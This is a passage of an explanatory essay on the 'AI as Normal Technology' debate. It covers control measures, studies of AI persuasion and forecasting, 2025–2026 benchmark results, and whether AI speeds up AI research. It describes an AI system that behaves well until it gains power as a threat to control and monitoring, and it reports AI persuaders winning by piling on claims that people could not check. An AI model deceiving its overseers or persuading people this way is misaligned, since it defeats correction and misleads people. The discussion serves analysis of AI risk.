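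Even if AI never overtakes people working with AI, those people may have little real control. "AI as Normal Technology" concedes that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. The pair then plays only as well as the program alone, so AI hasn't overtaken people with AI, but only because the person contributes nothing. If the same happened in running companies, people would be in charge in name only.

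Narayanan and Kapoor argue that growing capability leads to a loss of control only if the system also gains power, so they want to limit what AI systems are allowed to do. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will work and concentrate on withholding power. A company can give a system access only to the data it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor its behaviour and install automatic cut-offs, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve everything without looking. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they did it.

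"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that market forces will favour control. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. The cautious Waymo leads the driverless car market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

This works for faults that appear early, but a system that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look for it by examining a system's internals and by using other AI systems. These methods help, but nobody has shown that they would be enough against a system far more capable than today's. The essay also excludes military AI, where rival states may have the most reason to hand decisions to AI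 quickly.

### Two predicted limits near human performance

Narayanan and Kapoor predict limits near human ability in two fields, though they don't predict a general human-level plateau. They think AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They believe people are already close to the best possible performance in both, because so much depends on chance.

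The part of a forecaster's error that no skill can remove is called irreducible error. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between this and the forecast, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, then

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a true probability of 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22.

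Whether the perfect forecaster is "meaningfully" better depends on the measure. Her score is less than 5% lower, but if a betting market adopts the other forecaster's 60%, she can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, an expected profit of 17%. Scott Alexander discusses how the same result can look very small or very large in his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He adds that sports are a particularly hard test because leagues work to keep results uncertain.

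Narayanan and Kapoor did not define "meaningfully", and said it wasn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. For forecasting, a reasonable test would give AI and a trained team the same questions and the same information. AI would have to win often enough to rule out luck, and by enough to change decisions. For persuasion, AI would have to get noticeably more people to act against their own interests than skilled human persuaders could.

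### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The best test of persuasion so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and revised in November. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships and professional canvassers. The experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand and practise for hours, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses.

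AI moved people's opinions by about 14 percentage points compared with a control group, and the debaters moved them by 6 points less. Some debaters then used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. This narrowed the gap, but only slowing the AI down closed it.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
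|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI restricted to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

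The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, but AI still beat them by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

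Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. By their standard, giving a few pence to Save the Children is not acting against one's interests. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

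So the prediction as worded remains untested, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker, at least for written conversation. If skilled people were near the limit of persuasion, AI shouldn't have beaten them so consistently. The essay also claims that human slowness is irrelevant in most fields, but here it accounted for most of AI's advantage. People who use AI to persuade have no reason to slow it down, so the result matters even if it only reflects limited human patience.

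The prediction also covers only part of the danger of persuasion, because someone who changes her vote after talking to an AI may not be acting against her own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions their models promote.

### AI against expert forecasters

AI systems quickly got better at forecasting in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, reported that AI had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second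 and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Matching superforecasters is a high standard. The same article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

Most of these systems are ordinary language models with extra software that guides them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking one from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had split the work among three assistant programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7%. A forecaster who works with a rival company, Preseen, estimates in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week of a person's research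 in half an hour. For one question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic.

As that forecaster points out, tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as skilful. Luck also affects betting profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A gambler betting at fair odds has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, but among enough gamblers somebody will. Preseen's third place in the spring Metaculus Cup makes pure luck a less likely explanation.

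The July result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI drew level but did not "meaningfully" outperform. The September result counts only slightly against it. The Cup covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and it doesn't match AI against trained teams working with simple tools. AI forecasters may also be weaker outside standard questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier they had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on these questions. A government choosing between policies would mostly need answers to conditional questions.

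Narayanan and Kapoor had clarified their claim in the guide, a year before the Cup. They wrote that irreducible error can change over time, because better polls or better training can improve forecasts, and AI can help human forecasters too. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't give a decisive advantage to whoever can do the most computation. If AI matches the best human forecasters and stays at that level for several years, they will have been right. But top forecasters already use AI for research, and the more they rely on it, the harder it will be to tell whether people or machines have reached the limit.

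### Resilience instead of restriction

The essay's policy programme starts from a dilemma: letting only a few closely watched organisations have powerful AI might make sense if superintelligence were coming, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would do harm if AI is normal. Such policies, which they call nonproliferation, include licences for building powerful models and bans on publishing models for anyone to download. If AI is normal, the main dangers would be those that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies, such as inequality, discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance. Licences would leave fewer competitors and concentrate power and wealth in the firms that had them. Many products would also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

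The argument about inequality is plausible but incomplete. A government that restricted AI to a few firms could also tax them heavily or control their prices. Models that anyone can download still need computers, which a few large companies may own. The argument does show that the harm from restricting AI depends on the forecast, and that people who expect superintelligence should take this harm into account too.

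Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They sort the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second gives governments more expertise and makes developers of high-stakes systems more open about their work. The third includes early warning systems, defences against known dangers and protection for whistleblowers. They think these three groups would help however AI develops. The fourth includes encouraging openly published models and having several regulators instead of one. Measures in this group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

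"AI as Normal Technology" recommends pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may be difficult, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The paper also calls for stronger safety nets for people who lose work, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not try to settle the dilemma by estimating the probability of catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to base an estimate on. It calls a takeover by AI with the wrong aims "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The astronomers had seven years to take measurements, but the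 time AI researchers have depends on the speed of takeoff. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan linked the usefulness of ordinary policy to whether AI transforms the world in a year or two or over decades.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. His article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) argued that AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities will emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They agreed that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Safety from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. For example, software that finds security flaws far faster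 than any person has been freely available for years, and it became mainly a tool for defence.

They also argued that restriction would achieve little. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months can still be useful if defenders spend them repairing hospitals' and power companies' systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that testing models before release could provide that time. They also admitted that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly, and that governments have so far done little to build it. A plan that relies on competent government for decades isn't obviously easier to carry out than restricting a few companies.

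### The dispute with the AI 2027 authors

Two weeks before the essay appeared, a group that included Kokotajlo and Alexander published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. Alexander later responded to the essay. He was surprised by how little it covered recursive self-improvement, which he and his colleagues expected to begin within two to ten years. They thought the resulting systems would be so capable that most arguments about what AI can't do would be irrelevant.

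Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that the main obstacles lie outside the AI. A system can't get round a slow drug trial or an unreformed law by improving its own design. They therefore don't regard self-improvement as the central disagreement. Yet they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve it, which makes self-improvement more important to their case than the main text suggests. Narayanan returned to the subject of automated AI research in 2026.

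Alexander also disputed the predicted limit on forecasting. He saw no reason to think people had reached the highest possible accuracy, since evolution on the African savanna didn't select them for accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that he had ignored their premise that human ability comes from tools and training, not biology. That premise answers his point about evolution but doesn't explain why trained people with simple tools should be near the limit. For that, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their claim that forecasting needs relatively little computation.

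When the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027 if AI was a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look much like 2025. They declined to write scenarios for later decades because they think social effects depend on choices that people haven't yet made. They note that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly missed its social effects, as he acknowledged. This is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions about society, including the prediction that change will be slow.

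Olivia Helen S. (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, found the essay too comforting and suggested that it was popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She wanted them to face how much superintelligent AI could change, and to treat governance and alignment as urgent. The essay's appeal doesn't show that it is wrong, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject her premise, since they consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objected to the title, arguing that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. The guide partly agrees, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

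Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can find a consistent middle position between their view and AI 2027. But the guide says that a reader can accept their economic argument without their safety argument, as Thompson later did. Narayanan and Kapoor were working with the AI 2027 team on a joint statement of what they agree about. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. Such a system would test their theory better than counting users does. The theory would pass a serious test if agents reached that point in law or medicine and the profession then took decades to change, but would fail if the profession changed within months.

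## 2025 and 2026: Test results at and above human level

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many journalists and some computer scientists thought the growth was already slowing. If AI levels off near human ability, its progress should slow as it passes through the range of human performance. Test results from the following year make it possible to check this in a few fields.

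### The slowdown people expected after GPT-5

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, gave a technical reason to expect a slowdown. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large advances because OpenAI trained bigger models on more text, in a stage called pretraining. Some time after GPT-4, he wrote, AI companies found that making models bigger and adding more text brought smaller gains. From late 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to tuning a car instead of building a faster one. He expected products to improve but no more large leaps.

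Others reached the same conclusion from GPT-5 itself. The computer scientist David Bader said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that "the improvements are slowing down." An article in The Conversation (2025) asked whether AI had just plateaued. Two days after GPT-5's release, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

*New Scientist* reported that on many tests GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When the newsletter Obsolete asked which tests, the reporter named two, which Obsolete examined in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. As in El Louadi's graph of MMLU scores, the gains were bound to shrink once few marks were left. The share of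 HumanEval problems the models got wrong fell by a factor of three from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by a factor of five from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum, which gives a fairer comparison. It estimates the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. According to Obsolete, this was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The length increased 33-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling every 6.7 months. It then increased 27-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling every 6.1 months, so progress on this measure had not slowed.

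GPT-5 also looked like a small step because OpenAI had released other models since GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out at the time that much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already come with the "thinking" models o1 and o3.

Models have kept improving since. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 62 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model eleven weeks earlier, scored about 57. GPT-6.2 Sol, another new model, matched that score at about a sixth of the cost per task. The index has no human score, so it can't show how the models compare with people.

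### Puzzles that people can solve

Chollet's set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, has human scores for comparison. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tested the second version, ARC-AGI-2, on members of the public before releasing it in March 2025. The average participant scored 60%, while the best AI systems scored only a few per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 95.0% for that model.

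The 60% is the score of an average volunteer, not the limit of human ability, since every puzzle was solved by at least two participants. AI has passed the average person on this test without levelling off there, but a group of people working together could still match it.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who finished it, so it describes successful beginners. Models score well by completing levels in few actions compared with this baseline.

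According to ARC Prize, the best model at the March 2026 launch scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It gives every company's models the same minimal help, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes.

A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with this harness. Even with extended reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7%, far more than it did at full effort on the Standard harness. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the earlier score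 came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found that changing two settings tripled Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The fair comparison is therefore the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, which is still very large for six months.

With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because it thought an AI would need much more trial and error. The result is awkward for Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and doubted that large language models would ever be truly intelligent. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but did not claim that it was AGI. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

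### Why a score near 100% can't show a plateau

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. According to the technology site QbitAI, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch later corrected errors in the collection, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The two scores aren't exactly comparable because the sets differ, but the corrections could explain only part of such a large rise. There is no average human score for comparison because few people could attempt the problems.

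Scores on this test will now hardly rise, whatever happens to AI's ability. Suppose a model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones quadruples every year:

| Year | Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 30 |
| 3 | 16 | 94% | 14 |
| 4 | 64 | 98.5% | 4 |

The model's scores level off even though it keeps improving by the same factor. Errors in the answer key make the scores level off sooner. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores only 97%.

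People usually write tests that capable people can mostly pass, so an AI that overtakes them soon reaches the maximum score. Its scores would then level off just above human level even if its ability kept rising far beyond that. To tell whether ability itself has levelled off near human level, researchers need tasks with plenty of room to score above the best humans.

### Problems that nobody had solved

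Open problems in mathematics leave room for results above human level. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and AI companies have been eager to claim solutions. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten, but it had found existing solutions in papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

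On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from Astra, which it had not yet released. Three solved problems that Erdős had posed, according to Quanta Magazine. This time Bloom called the results "big news" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). No journal had reviewed them. Software can check each step of a formal proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

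The announcement also left out the failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and hadn't disclosed how many. The success rate is therefore unknown, and ten successes in twelve attempts would be stronger evidence of ability than ten in a thousand.

Epoch's next benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), counted failures as well as successes. It consisted of 68 difficult and interesting conjectures that were still open in August. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It had $300 and 72 hours per problem, with no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

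By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, before any peer review. OpenAI warned that proofs not checked by machine could contain errors. The 3% measures one model under fixed conditions, but the count of 17 includes solutions from attempts with larger budgets, and the number of failed attempts is unknown.

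Even two solutions are significant, because mathematicians had solved none of the problems in the set. Bloom had selected only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. AI has therefore gone past what people had achieved in this field, but this doesn't make Astra a better mathematician than people overall. Some of the problems may have received little human effort, and people chose which ones the AI should try.

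OpenAI also gives a measurable example of progress. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI says Astra then helped reduce it to 186.

### Research without an answer key

AI has done much worse at research that no computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model sees no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would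 for a leading conference.

The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed broken computers and run hundreds of experiments, and the graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible. But the agents soon abandoned these hypotheses after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

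The agents also had AI reviewers, which caught many of the faults that the human graders later found. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Training on a good reviewer's judgements might help, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

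Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose theory predicts slow change, were on the team. However, the team released the reviews and had recorded its members' predictions beforehand. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. Most members had also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which didn't happen. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Nobody has yet reported the same test with GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

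Kirgis and colleagues also list experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research, for example by finding ways to train a small language model faster. A computer can measure training speed within minutes, so an agent can try many changes and keep whichever works best. The agent has no comparable way to measure whether a hypothesis deserves another week of work or whether a dataset is convincing. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well agents do research that can't be checked quickly.

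AI can do well even at some tasks where results are slow or uncertain to check. It has already matched the best human forecasters and beaten expert persuaders in written conversation. But forecasters can test themselves against thousands of past events, and persuasion researchers can survey thousands of participants. Research projects that take months provide far fewer results to learn from.

### Partial credit and reliability

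Scores for office work can also make AI look more capable than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, but this score includes partial credit. If every task had ten parts, a model that did seven parts of each would score 70% without finishing any of them. A model that finished 70% of the tasks and failed completely at the rest would get the same score but be far more useful to an employer, because somebody would have to find and complete whatever the first model left undone.

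Reliability raises a similar problem. In a test on spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A user who asks each question only once can't tell which ones the model answers unreliably.

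METR calculates the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time and the length it can complete 80% of the time. The 80% length is usually several times shorter. Even an 80% success rate is low for work with many stages, because five stages that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 33% of the time.

But the gap between the task lengths that models complete with 50% and 80% reliability may be only a delay. If the 80% length is a fifth of the 50% length, and both double every seven months, models will be 80% reliable at tasks of today's 50% length in about 16 months. Unreliability would be evidence of a limit if the 80% length stopped growing while the 50% length kept rising.

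### Rapid progress without superintelligence

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the unevenness will last. Many researchers at AI companies have told him that AI will do their jobs better than they do within a few years. He thinks they are extrapolating from how quickly AI has improved at engineering. Much of the work of training and running models has a clear measure of success, such as the cost of an answer, so agents can keep improving it. He expects AI to become superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years, and the cost of running models to fall steeply.

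This would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". He doubts they will have economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and programming. He makes a partial exception for the sciences, where they can already search the literature and connect distant subjects better than people can. He isn't sure whether that will begin a new era of discovery or only speed up science on its current course.

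Lambert's view fits the rejected papers well, since those agents could do the engineering but not judge what was worth doing. It is harder to reconcile with his forecast that AI could automate research on the design and training data of the current class of models within two or three years. If agents can do that, they might also find a design that learns to make better judgements. Lambert would need to explain why agents would improve the current class of models but never discover a better one.

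Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, agrees that AI's abilities are "spiky", but he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away and that in mathematics AI was already superintelligent in many ways. He thinks safety depends on whether a system combines persuasion, strategic thinking and skill at cyberattacks. He expects strategic thinking to improve as people give AI larger responsibilities, such as running a company.

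There is less evidence for AI's ability to run companies than for its ability to persuade people or attack computers. In writing, AI can already persuade people better than experts can. Attacks on computers are easy to check because they either work or don't. On a test that OpenAI built from software flaws discovered between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. But a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the outcome, so an AI would learn slowly from running companies. Turner's date therefore depends on progress in running companies. His point about danger doesn't depend on that date, because an AI that was superhuman only at persuasion and cyberattacks could do great harm without being a general superintelligence.

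### Which limits remain possible

The mathematical results contradict the claim that AI can't go much beyond people in any field. They are also evidence against the idea that human intelligence is near the highest level possible. AI may still level off in work where feedback is slow or success is hard to judge. This could include much of science, management and politics, so a limit there would greatly affect the economy even if AI became superhuman at everything a computer can check.

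So far, the evidence for even this narrower limit shows a weakness more than a plateau. Kirgis and colleagues measured ability at only one point in time, so they couldn't show it levelling off. Their agents' papers were also far worse than the human researchers', so a plateau there would be well below human level. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models. If newer agents still did the engineering easily but kept scoring 1 and 2, a lasting limit on research judgement would become much more plausible.

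## 2026: Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI agents do best at research when a computer can check the results quickly, as it can for much of the work of building AI. If agents speed up this work, the next agents arrive sooner and can help more. Davidson's model includes this feedback, which shortened his forecast for the takeoff from twelve years to five, but in 2023 he had to guess how strong it would be. By late 2026 there was some evidence on this from inside a leading AI company.

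### When each improvement comes faster than the last

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI and have a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets more work out of those chips, so doubling the quality of the software is like doubling the number of AI researchers. But improvements also get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, from a workforce that is twice as large. So

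time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last and takes 1.35 times as long. If *r* is 1.3, it needs only 1.7 times as much research and takes 0.85 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 years | 13.4 years |
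| 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.3 | 3 weeks | 16 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With *r* at 1.3, any number of further doublings would fit into the first 20 months, so only something the formula leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, could end the process. Ord's equation uses *r* for a different quantity, equal to 2 − 1/*r* in the terms used here, but growth becomes explosive when *r* is above 1 under either definition.

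Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed in 2025 that it was about 1.2, but thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was plausible. That range includes both a slowdown and a very fast explosion. If the easy improvements run out, *r* could also start above 1 and later fall below it, and the explosion would end early.

### Waiting for experiments

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They may do less, because testing an idea about AI usually means training a model, and the researchers have to share the chips. A moderate shortage of chips would be enough to turn the explosion into a slowdown. If doubling the number of researchers raised useful research by only half, then with *r* at 1.3, each doubling of software quality would need 1.7 times as much research from a workforce that does 1.5 times as much, so it would take about 14%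 longer than the last.

Better software partly relieves the shortage of computing power. If a new method trains the same model with half the computation, researchers can run twice as many trials. This helps less if they can judge an idea only by trying it in the largest models.

Progress wouldn't stop if *r* were below 1, because companies also keep buying chips. But software improvements alone couldn't keep progress accelerating, and the pace would depend partly on how fast people could build chip factories and power stations.

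In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI systems with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could keep finding better ways to use them, with gains of many orders of magnitude before progress runs out. If they could, the world might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks the existing evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in it. He sees this as the main point on which he differs from people who expect superintelligence soon.

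Data could be a bottleneck too. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that Patel, a podcaster, carried out with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The datasets improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Patel argues that this is ordinary machine learning work that AI could take over, and that it doesn't need experts in other subjects.

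The study makes a shortage of new human text look less serious, but it covers only pretraining and public datasets. Developers also train models on tasks that need somebody to write the problem and decide what counts as a good answer, and this work is harder to hand to an AI.

### Research tasks and research

Narayanan argued in 2026 that automating research tasks isn't the same as automating research. AI can do more and more of a machine learning researcher's daily work, such as writing code, running experiments and reading results, but somebody still has to decide what is worth finding out.

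Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objected that before an AI can improve a measure of progress, somebody has to define the measure so that the AI can't cheat. She thinks that turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel skipped over it in an earlier essay predicting superintelligence by 2030.

Patel replied that AI research already has good measures. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open problems in mathematics it solves. He also thinks a method that works in one field tends to work in others. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but their design also proved good at writing and generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models are now useful for much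 else.

He concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. They can't do his video editor's job, for example. But he claims that AI needs to become very good only at AI research, after which the systems it builds could learn the other jobs. On this view, progress comparable to that between GPT-3 and GPT-6 could happen in one year.

The history of the transformer supports his view of how widely a good method can spread. But in these cases people chose which methods to pursue, and they recognised that a result in translation might matter elsewhere. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at this kind of judgement. Even with an excellent measure of progress, a company still has to choose which of its many ideas to test in an expensive training run.

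An agent could partly make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas, which works well as long as each trial takes little compute. If the ideas that matter show their value only in large models that take a lot of compute to train, the agent won't be able to try everything. The disagreement about judgement is therefore linked to the one about chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for signs of this feedback at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

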